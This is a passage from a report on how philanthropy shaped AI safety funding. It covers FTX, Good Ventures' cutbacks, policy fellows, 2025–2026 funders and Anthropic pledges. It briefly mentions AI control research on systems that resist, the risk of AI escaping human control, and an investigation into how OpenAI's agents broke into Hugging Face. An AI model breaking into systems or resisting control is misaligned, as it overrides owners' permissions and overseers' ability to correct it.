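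Coefficient Giving now appeals directly to outside donors. It estimates that the gifts it recommends to them are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, partly because some organisations are a poor fit for Good Ventures. The estimate is plausible if Good Ventures, the largest funder, avoids whole areas for reasons unrelated to their quality. However, Coefficient Giving is looking for new donors, so it has an incentive to present these gifts favourably.

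### The FTX Future Fund

For most of 2022, the field seemed to have found a second very large funder. The FTX Future Fund opened in February with money from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange Sam Bankman-Fried had founded. The survey puts the fund's AI safety grants at about $20 million by June and $32 million by August. At that pace, it would have given more to AI safety in a year than Open Philanthropy did in 2023.

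The fund made grants to a wide range of recipients. Ought, a non-profit, received $5 million to build Elicit, a research assistant, and Lionel Levine at Cornell received $1.5 million for research on alignment theory. AI Impacts received $250,000 for a survey of when AI might outperform people. The fund also gave $490,000 for a training programme and $30,000 for prizes at a computer vision conference. It seems to have accepted only about 4 per cent of applications.

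FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 and the fund closed. As part of the bankruptcy process, recipients had to return many of the donations received after 11 August. The $32 million comes from the fund's list of grants, which includes promises as well as payments, so it may be too high, according to the survey. The $12 million that the fund added after June is the least certain part, because a grant from July or August could easily still have been unpaid in November.

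An organisation that had already hired people with this money was worse off than one that had never received it, because it owed salaries, could not count on the next instalment, and might have to repay the last one. Every other organisation in the same position was applying to the same few remaining donors.

SFF gave about $30 million to AI safety in 2023, more than half of the survey's $53 million total for SFF since 2019. The timing suggests that Tallinn's money filled part of the gap, although SFF might have expanded anyway. Bankman-Fried's conviction for fraud in November 2023 also damaged effective altruism's reputation, as Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* points out, which probably made it harder to attract new donors.

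Moskovitz later wrote that when FTX appeared, "it felt like plurality was happening". He did not think two large funders were enough, but he expected more to follow. The second funder gave the field less protection than it seemed to, because the failure of one company could end its funding within days.

### Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024

The second shock came from the main funder, Good Ventures, which announced that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes" and by default would not fund new ones. The sub-causes it was dropping made up less than 5 per cent of its yearly grants and less than 10 per cent of any one focus area. Good Ventures said that working in so many areas had stretched its leaders too thin, and that the decision didn't reflect the value of the work. GrantExec's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a summary of tax filings, lists $312 million of grants in 2024, so the cuts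 probably came to less than about $16 million a year across all causes.

That was a small share for Good Ventures, but some recipients lost most of their support. Todd's list of the areas it had stopped funding includes:

- the rationality community, including Lightcone, CFAR, SPARC and MIRI
- many Republican-leaning think tanks, such as the Foundation for American Innovation
- problems that would remain even if AI did what people intended, such as whether digital minds can suffer
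- outreach to secondary school students.

Open Philanthropy had supported several of these organisations for years. Lightcone now faced a major shortfall.

Moskovitz explained his reasons in the discussion under Berger's post. He said that he felt responsible for what he funded, and that each area used up his attention and political influence and added stress. Money was not the constraint. After disagreeing with enough results, he no longer sufficiently trusted Open Philanthropy's judgement, and he could not investigate every recipient himself. He also objected to what he saw as the rationality community's tolerance of fringe opinions, and wrote, "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore".

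Habryka called the policy a blacklist. He thought Good Ventures should have judged Lightcone by its effect on AI risk, regardless of its opinion of the people around Lightcone. He also argued that other donors, including Tallinn, Buterin and Jed McCaleb, had come to AI safety through this kind of unusual work. Moskovitz doubted that, and thought the movement might have attracted many more donors without such work. Neither had evidence that could settle the disagreement, because it depends on whether people who never donated would otherwise have done so.

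Other funders replaced some of the money. SFF had planned to give between $5 million and $15 million in its 2024 round and gave more than $19 million. It gave $1.1 million to the Center for AI Safety, to which Open Philanthropy had made an exit grant the year before, and $1.6 million to the centre's political arm. The research group Rethink Priorities lost support for its work on insects and wild animals. McCaleb's Navigation Fund agreed to fund the insect work through 2026, but the group had no secure funding for many of the other projects, according to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*.

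The replacement was incomplete. Todd, who helped choose SFF's grants that year, guessed that organisations in the areas Good Ventures avoided could reach only about a quarter of the philanthropic money for AI safety. He estimated that these organisations had to be 1.5 to 3 times as cost-effective as other applicants to get a grant. If he is right, good projects went without money while weaker ones in favoured areas received it.

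People disagree about how far the policy excluded the political right. Habryka said that Open Philanthropy was very hesitant to fund anything associated with the American right, and one participant in the discussion replied that this was false. Others mentioned grants to the Niskanen Center, a centrist think tank with libertarian roots, and to a criminal justice project at the American Conservative Union, but those grants came before the change. Someone else suggested a Norwegian think tank, which has little to do with American politics. In October 2025 Good Ventures became open to a wider range of proposals on "right-of-center AI policy" and to work on digital minds. This suggests there had been a restriction, even if Habryka overstated it.

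More funders would reduce this kind of risk but create another. One participant pointed out that a single main funder can refuse to support projects that would embarrass or harm everyone else, while a project with ten possible funders needs only one of them to agree. This person thought FTX's fast giving had already paid for some things that looked bad.

### Dissent among researchers

The best-known criticism from inside the field is *Democratising Risk* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer, then at FHI, and Luke Kemp of CSER. They argued that existential risk research relied on a "techno-utopian" view of the future that few people share, and that a field claiming to act for all humanity should include more methods and values. When they published it, they said some colleagues had urged them not to, partly for fear of losing funding from effective altruism donors.

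This criticism could hold even if no funder punished anyone. In 2015, Open Philanthropy itself worried that people who hoped for its money would be less frank. The few who do object may be those with permanent posts or nothing left to lose.

A defender can answer that Cremer and Kemp did publish, and that fear of retaliation does not show that retaliation happened. Effective altruists also criticise their main funder often and in public. The agreement has other explanations too. Campos and Schiff connect the charge of a "near-monoculture" mainly with the norms of the rationality community, and note that MIRI and FHI wrote most of the early influential articles.

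In the 2024 exchange, Moskovitz agreed with Habryka that his own decisions had a chilling effect, which supports Cremer and Kemp on that point. He said this was not his aim and offered to try to reduce it. Habryka could speak freely partly because he had already lost the funding. It is unclear how many papers or objections the fear of losing funding has prevented, because people rarely report what they decided not to write.

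### Policy fellows in Washington

Critics outside the field worry more about political influence. The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays for fellows with technical knowledge to work in government and think tanks, and Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of fellows. Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* reports that staff funded by Open Philanthropy worked in all three Senate offices that Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, had asked to investigate AI. More than half a dozen sceptical researchers told Politico that this network skewed how policymakers discussed AI. One critic, Hanson, called the money "overwhelmingly lopsided".

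The arrangement is troubling even if every fellow is honest, because a senator with little technical knowledge depends on staff to decide which experts to call and which risks to take seriously. If the same foundation pays the adviser, the think tank that wrote the report and the academic who testifies, the senator may hear the same opinion from all three and mistake it for independent agreement. Good Ventures' 2024 grants included $17.89 million for CSET, $11.84 million for Horizon and $10.5 million for RAND, together about 13 per cent of its giving that year.

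Supporters can reply that Congress needs people who understand the technology and someone has to pay them. A fellow's funding also doesn't determine what the fellow recommends. CSET and RAND work on many questions besides catastrophic risk, so the $40 million doesn't measure spending on one point of view.

Politico's evidence shows more clearly that the fellows had access than that they had influence. To demonstrate influence, a critic would need to identify advice or draft laws that changed because of the fellows, preferably by comparing their offices with similar offices that had no fellows. Access is still a serious concern, because the laws may already be in force by the time such evidence exists.

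### Did donors construct the field?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about technology and the media, makes the broadest claim, that a small circle of donors constructed the field of AI existential risk with half a billion dollars. She later raised the figure to more than $1 billion because her first total had left out FLI's $665 million. In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, used her research to argue that public distrust of AI was "manufactured" (Fortune, 2025). Open Philanthropy, which she had called by far the largest donor, rejected the charge.

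Her case doesn't depend on any single grant. Donors paid for the first institutes, the forums where people discussed the risk, the courses that recruited students, the fellowships that placed them in government, and journalism about AI. Open Philanthropy is the largest donor to the Tarbell Center, which funds reporters who cover AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. A reader who finds a professor, an official and a journalist all worried about the risk may not realise that they have the same donor.

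Her first total is about right. The survey's figures for Open Philanthropy, SFF, the LTFF and the FTX Future Fund add up to about $431 million, and two large cryptocurrency gifts to MIRI and FLI bring this to roughly $470 million. The higher total is less informative because more than half of it is Buterin's gift, which FLI had not spent when most of the institutions she describes were growing.

Sharing a funder can also make organisations look more closely connected than they are. The Washington Examiner, for instance, correctly describes FLI as funded by Open Philanthropy, but Open Philanthropy's early grants to FLI, including its share of the 2015 competition, came to about $1.9 million, less than a third of 1 per cent of Buterin's gift.

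The word "constructed" fits poorly with the order of events. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were writing about the danger when they had almost no money. Stuart Russell and many other researchers had taken it seriously by early 2015, before Open Philanthropy made its first AI grant. The large sums came later and paid for growth. But without Thiel, Tallinn and Martin, there might have been no institutes to develop the argument.

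To support his version, Sacks would have to show that people distrust AI because of these organisations, and not because of their own experience or fears about their jobs. The size of the donations can't establish that. AI companies have had far more money to make the opposite case. OpenAI alone had raised more than $11 billion from investors, according to the survey.

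## How the early grants shaped later funding

The donors whom Weiss-Blatt described had far more money to give by 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Biosecurity, its top priority among catastrophic risks in 2015, received $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in the first part of 2026.

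Several other large funders had also appeared. Some of this growth resulted from grants made before 2020, but much of it has other causes.

### The main funders in 2025 and 2026

The table shows AI safety funding in millions of dollars. The first row uses Coefficient Giving's own figures, and the rest come from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, an online digest for people looking for grants.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | Basis of the 2026 figure |
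|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 351 | Over 1,000 | Its own forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | First half of the year, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | A guess at part of a $1 billion plan |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Its stated plan |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 30 | Middle of its stated range |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Estimate |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 | Not stated |

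Longview mainly advises wealthy donors, and Macroscopic is a Swiss non-profit that also makes investments. If the estimates are right, the total rises from about $490 million to about $1.8 billion. Coefficient Giving's share falls from 72 to 56 per cent, although its spending nearly triples. These shares are rough because some money may be counted in two rows. The OpenAI Foundation's work on "AI resilience" also covers the effects of AI on young people, which this report does not count as AI safety.

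Coefficient Giving's figures are commitments, which may take years to pay out. In 2026 it recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety group. Together these grants add about $138 million to its commitments but pay out about $58 million a year.

More of Coefficient Giving's money now comes from outside Good Ventures. It directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from other donors, according to its *Annual Reviews*. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that she had always intended the research to serve other donors too. The early history partly supports this. GiveWell Labs began in 2011 with promises from several donors, but for years Open Philanthropy concentrated on spending Good Ventures' money.

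### Pledges from Anthropic

Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 could eventually produce much larger donations. The figures below use the offer price of $83 a share and the share counts and estimates from Canelakes (2026), *'Voluntary, revocable'*.

| Source | Value, $ billion | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 70 | Holds the shares, but has no timetable for gifts |
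| Employees' pledged shares | 20 | Most staff must wait up to 180 days to sell |
| Anthropic's match for employees | 46 | Depends on the employees' pledges |
| Founders' pledge | 112 | Founders can withdraw it, and must wait up to a year to sell all their shares |

The total is about $248 billion, and nobody has promised a particular share of it to AI safety. If 1 per cent went to AI safety over ten years, the field would receive about $250 million a year, equal to the bulletin's forecast for the OpenAI Foundation in 2026. Ten per cent would provide about $2.5 billion a year, more than all the funders in the first table combined.

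The fund may have other priorities. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) cites help for workers who lose out because of AI as an example of what the fund could support. Anthropic keeps its AI safety research inside the company because the research has both commercial and public value.

Most of its other recent commitments are also for purposes other than AI safety. It promised $50 million for non-profits in the San Francisco Bay Area and paid the first $500,000 to a food bank and three other local causes. It also committed $200 million to work on AI's effects on jobs and $150 million to a fellowship at non-profits. The commitment closest to AI safety is the $40 million it gave in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Canelakes classes that as policy spending, not charity.

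The founders could keep their promise without giving up control of Anthropic. Sataua (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that each could give away 98 per cent of their shares and still help to direct a special share with 50.1 per cent of the shareholder vote. This removes one common reason for founders to keep their stock, though they may still find others. The historian Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press, in the article that KSL carried, that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

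Coefficient Giving is already paying organisations to expand, partly so that they can use the pledged money well if it arrives. If it doesn't, they could end up with larger payrolls and few donors able to replace Coefficient Giving.

### Older foundations and governments

Older foundations have put a lot of money into AI, but mostly for other purposes. By 2017 the Omidyar Network, the Knight and Hewlett foundations and the investor Reid Hoffman had given $26 million for a programme on AI ethics and governance at MIT and Harvard, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). That was nearly three times Farquhar's estimate of all AI safety spending that year. In 2018 Stephen Schwarzman, head of the investment firm Blackstone, gave MIT $350 million for a college of computing.

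Some of these foundations have moved closer to AI safety. The Omidyar Network bought a stake in Anthropic in 2024 to hold the company to its ethical commitments. The Packard Foundation awarded the SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for meetings where leading scientists from around the world discuss AI risks. Schmidt Sciences, which former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy founded, spent $10 million on 27 AI safety grants in 2025.

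Governments can outspend all of these funders. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. This was more than the three main AI safety funds gave in all of 2023, though it was start-up money rather than an annual budget.

### The comparison with climate change

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argues that AI safety still has too little money by comparing it with climate change. It puts philanthropic funding for climate change at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times its estimate for AI safety in 2024.

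Coefficient Giving's comparison with climate philanthropy implies that AI safety funding was $450 million to $750 million in 2024, four to seven times the $111.2 million in the survey of the field's funding. Coefficient Giving probably counted more kinds of work, but it didn't publish a breakdown with the comparison. With the survey's total, climate philanthropy would be 81 to 135 times as large as AI safety funding. If AI safety funding reaches $1.8 billion in 2026, the 2023 climate total will be five to eight times as large.

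The ratio also doesn't show how much money AI safety needs. Climate donors can pay for work in every country and in many industries, while Coefficient Giving considers its own staff time the main limit on its AI grants. It would be more useful to know how much good the next million dollars would do in each field, which the totals don't show.

### Organisations that survived

Early grants can affect the present most directly by keeping organisations running, but FHI has closed, and MIRI now works mainly on policy and public communication. The largest recent grants have gone to newer groups, such as Epoch, which was founded in 2022. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

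The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is the clearest example of an early recipient that later had a wide effect. Funded by Tallinn, Musk and Good Ventures, it was already well established when Buterin donated to it in 2021. In 2023 it published the open letter asking AI laboratories to pause.

Campos and Schiff list the letter as one of three events that intensified public concern about AI that year. The second was a one-sentence statement on extinction risk from the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy also funded. The third was Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google, which has no evident connection to any of the grants.

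The letter's effect on later funding is the least certain step in this causal chain. Officials and donors were already reacting to ChatGPT, and no one has shown that a particular funder gave more because of the letter. It is also uncertain how much Good Ventures helped FLI survive, because its grants were small and Open Philanthropy had expected other donors to cover most of FLI's costs.

### People who moved into foundations, companies and governments

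Early grants also paid people who later controlled much larger sums. Luke Muehlhauser worked at the Singularity Institute from 2011, when its total income was less than $1 million and its supporters included Thiel, Tallinn and many small donors. He later moved to Open Philanthropy. In 2026 he and a colleague, Catherine Brewer, recommended the $68 million for Epoch, more than twice what the funder had given it in the previous four years.

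The last link is the weakest, because Epoch was an existing grantee with a good reputation and another grantmaker would probably have supported it too. Muehlhauser's effect is the difference between his recommendation and the one a colleague would have made in his place, which nobody can observe.

Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, took a similar path. He won $50,000 in FLI's 2015 competition, worked at OpenAI, and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that later incubated an organisation to evaluate companies' AI systems. The link between the grant and his later career is the weakest in this sequence, because he was already working on AI safety and $50,000 probably didn't determine what he did next.

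Moves into government jobs are harder to trace to the early grants. Coefficient Giving mentions that people who took courses from BlueDot Impact, a training organisation it funds, now work at the UK AI Security Institute, but BlueDot started in 2022, so this resulted from later grants. Jason Matheny had already run a government research agency before Open Philanthropy funded CSET, so he is not a good example either.

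### Methods that other funders copied

In 2026 Oliver Habryka announced Lightcone Commons, a second grant programme that uses SFF's S-process, in which a funder divides money among several independent recommenders. Tallinn first used this method with a spreadsheet in 2019. The new programme aims to take less of everyone's time and to run four rounds a year, with about $20 million expected in 2026.

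SFF and Lightcone Commons share people and money. Habryka had worked on SFF, and Tallinn is one of the first donors to both. Adoption by a foundation with no such ties would therefore be better evidence that the method had persuaded other funders. However, Dustin Moskovitz is a surprising early donor to Lightcone Commons, because his foundation had stopped funding Lightcone two years earlier.

Coefficient Giving still funds respected people to start institutions, as it did early on with Stuart Russell at Berkeley. In 2026 it approved an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

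The funder has become somewhat less cautious. It approved Tsimerman's grant 12 days after the first conversation, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. In 2016, Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours studying MIRI's research before a grant one-twentieth the size of Tsimerman's. Moving faster makes sense if transformative AI may arrive within a few years and staff are scarce, but it also makes mistakes easier to miss, and a mistake now costs more.

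OpenAI's history has made other funders cautious. Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI, a non-profit AI laboratory, is used to foundations asking, "How do we know you won't pull an OpenAI?" She turned down an offer to raise $100 million because it would have required EleutherAI to give up its charitable status.

### Laboratory wealth that became donations

Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant helped fund OpenAI when it was still a non-profit. After OpenAI restructured in 2025, its foundation held shares worth about $130 billion. By mid-2026 the foundation had made $130 million in grants and planned to give $1 billion across all its causes that year.

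The Chronicle of Philanthropy puts donations to OpenAI over its first four years at about $137 million, around a third of it from Musk. If that total includes all of Open Philanthropy's grant, the grant made up about 22 per cent of it. This share makes the grant look more important than the 3 per cent of promised money that Hoffman mentioned. But later investors, staff and customers created most of the company's value, so it doesn't follow that the grant produced 22 per cent of the foundation's giving.

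The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that OpenAI needed the grant to survive and grow. The grant's defenders think OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere. If so, the foundation might be about as rich today without the grant.

Anthropic's pledges have an even looser connection to the early grants. Tallinn and Moskovitz bought shares in the company rather than making grants to it. Some of the founders were interested in effective giving long before they started Anthropic. Jared Kaplan recalls that as doctoral students, he and Dario Amodei shared a car and discussed which charities do the most good. Friends and colleagues in effective altruism may have strengthened that interest, but it did not begin with Open Philanthropy's AI grants.

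By November 2026, little of this wealth had reached AI safety organisations. Tallinn's Anthropic stake was worth billions, but he could not yet sell it, and SFF planned to give $20 million to $40 million in 2026, about as much as the year before.

### What would have happened anyway

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is a good reason to doubt that Open Philanthropy created the interest in AI risk. The book appeared in 2014, before Open Philanthropy had made any AI grants, and it helped change Karnofsky's own mind. But it is also evidence that earlier funders mattered. James Martin's money had helped pay Bostrom and his colleagues for years, and the book drew heavily on ideas from people at MIRI and FHI. Bostrom might have written it in an ordinary philosophy department, but he would have had fewer people nearby working on the same questions.

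Chatbots probably contributed more to the recent growth in funding than any grant did. Campos and Schiff describe the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as the point when AI risk moved from specialist circles into public debate. Coefficient Giving cites similar reasons for its expansion in 2026, including rapid technical progress, AI systems that write software largely on their own, and the revenue of AI companies. None of these developments resulted from its early grants, unless its support for OpenAI contributed to them.

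Companies would have employed safety researchers even without philanthropic funding, because they need systems that follow instructions. Anthropic says its safety research has commercial value. However, early grants may have affected what the first teams studied. Several members of those teams came from MIRI, FHI and FLI, and MIRI and FHI popularised many of the concepts in use today, such as "alignment" and "corrigibility" (a system's willingness to let people correct it).

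Governments had their own reasons to act, especially fears about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and would probably have set up some form of testing as AI systems became more capable. Without the earlier work, they might have started later or paid less attention to the risk of an AI system escaping human control.

The older foundations' grants give a rough idea of what AI philanthropy would have looked like without the early AI safety donors. These foundations gave generously to computer science and AI ethics but very little to preventing catastrophe, which suggests that the early donors changed which problems received money. The comparison is imperfect, since some foundations may have stayed away from catastrophic risk because Open Philanthropy was already funding it.

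A few early grants could have a large effect on one year's funding just by starting the field sooner, even if the same funding would have arrived eventually. If other donors had followed Coefficient Giving's path exactly one year later, they would have committed $351 million in 2026 instead of about $1 billion. With a two-year delay, they would have committed $168 million.

The value of this head start depends on whether the grants also sped up AI. If they brought safety work forward by two years and powerful AI forward by one, researchers gained one year of preparation. If they brought both forward by two years, researchers gained no extra time, even though the budget in 2026 was larger. The evidence doesn't establish how far the grants brought forward either safety work or powerful AI.

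### Coefficient Giving's account of its successes

Coefficient Giving's appeal to new donors lists examples from ten years of AI grants. The table shows the main examples and the outside support Coefficient Giving provides for them.

| Recipient | Reported result | Outside support |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench and LAB-Bench | Tests of cyber and biological risks before AI systems are released | National AI safety institutes use them |
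| Epoch AI | Public data on AI progress | Citations from the British government and the 2025 International AI Safety Report |
| CSET | Data for policymakers and researchers | None given |
| Redwood Research | Ways to keep AI under control even if it resists | The UK AI Security Institute now does similar work |
| Theorem | Tools to check code written by AI | Investment from Y Combinator, which backs new companies |
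| MATS | 80 per cent of its alumni work in AI safety and security | None, since this is MATS's own figure |
| BlueDot Impact | More than 4,500 people on its courses | None given |

Epoch has the best outside evidence that its work is useful. Other organisations use its work, and a New York Times columnist gave it an award in 2024. The evidence for Redwood is also fairly strong, because a government institute has taken up its area of research. Redwood's chief scientist later helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These examples show that people outside the funder's circle found the work useful, but not that it has made a catastrophe less likely.

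The training results are harder to interpret. MATS matches new researchers with experienced mentors, and it presumably selects people who already want to work on AI safety. If 80 out of 100 participants entered the field but 60 would have done so anyway, the programme added 20 people. BlueDot's figure includes everyone who enrolled, so it may include people who never finished a course.

Theorem's investors probably expect its product to sell, which is evidence that the technology is promising but weaker evidence of its value for safety. The account also describes what two think tanks, RAND and the Center for a New American Security, are studying, but gives no results.

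Coefficient Giving's list includes CSET but leaves out several of the largest early grants, including those to OpenAI, MIRI, FHI and Russell's centre at Berkeley. Coefficient Giving may have preferred recent examples that new donors would understand quickly, but a fair account of the decade would include the $30 million for OpenAI and the large award to FHI, much of which FHI could not spend.

Alongside the list, Coefficient Giving admits one clear failure. It was slow to increase its support for technical safety research as AI systems improved, and by 2025 it was trying to catch up. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a smaller, independent fund, had filled part of the gap. Coefficient Giving also says it sometimes wished other funders had made different bets from its own. Both admissions are useful, but they also support its appeal for more donors, because one funder's mistakes are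 a good reason for others to join.

Accounts of other failures and missed chances come mainly from people outside Open Philanthropy. Habryka blames Open Philanthropy for discouraging his early attempts to bring in new donors, and Sandberg describes how FHI's growth ended in a hiring freeze. The OpenAI grant may prove to be the biggest success or failure, but Open Philanthropy never published the thorough review it had planned for the end of the grant's three years.
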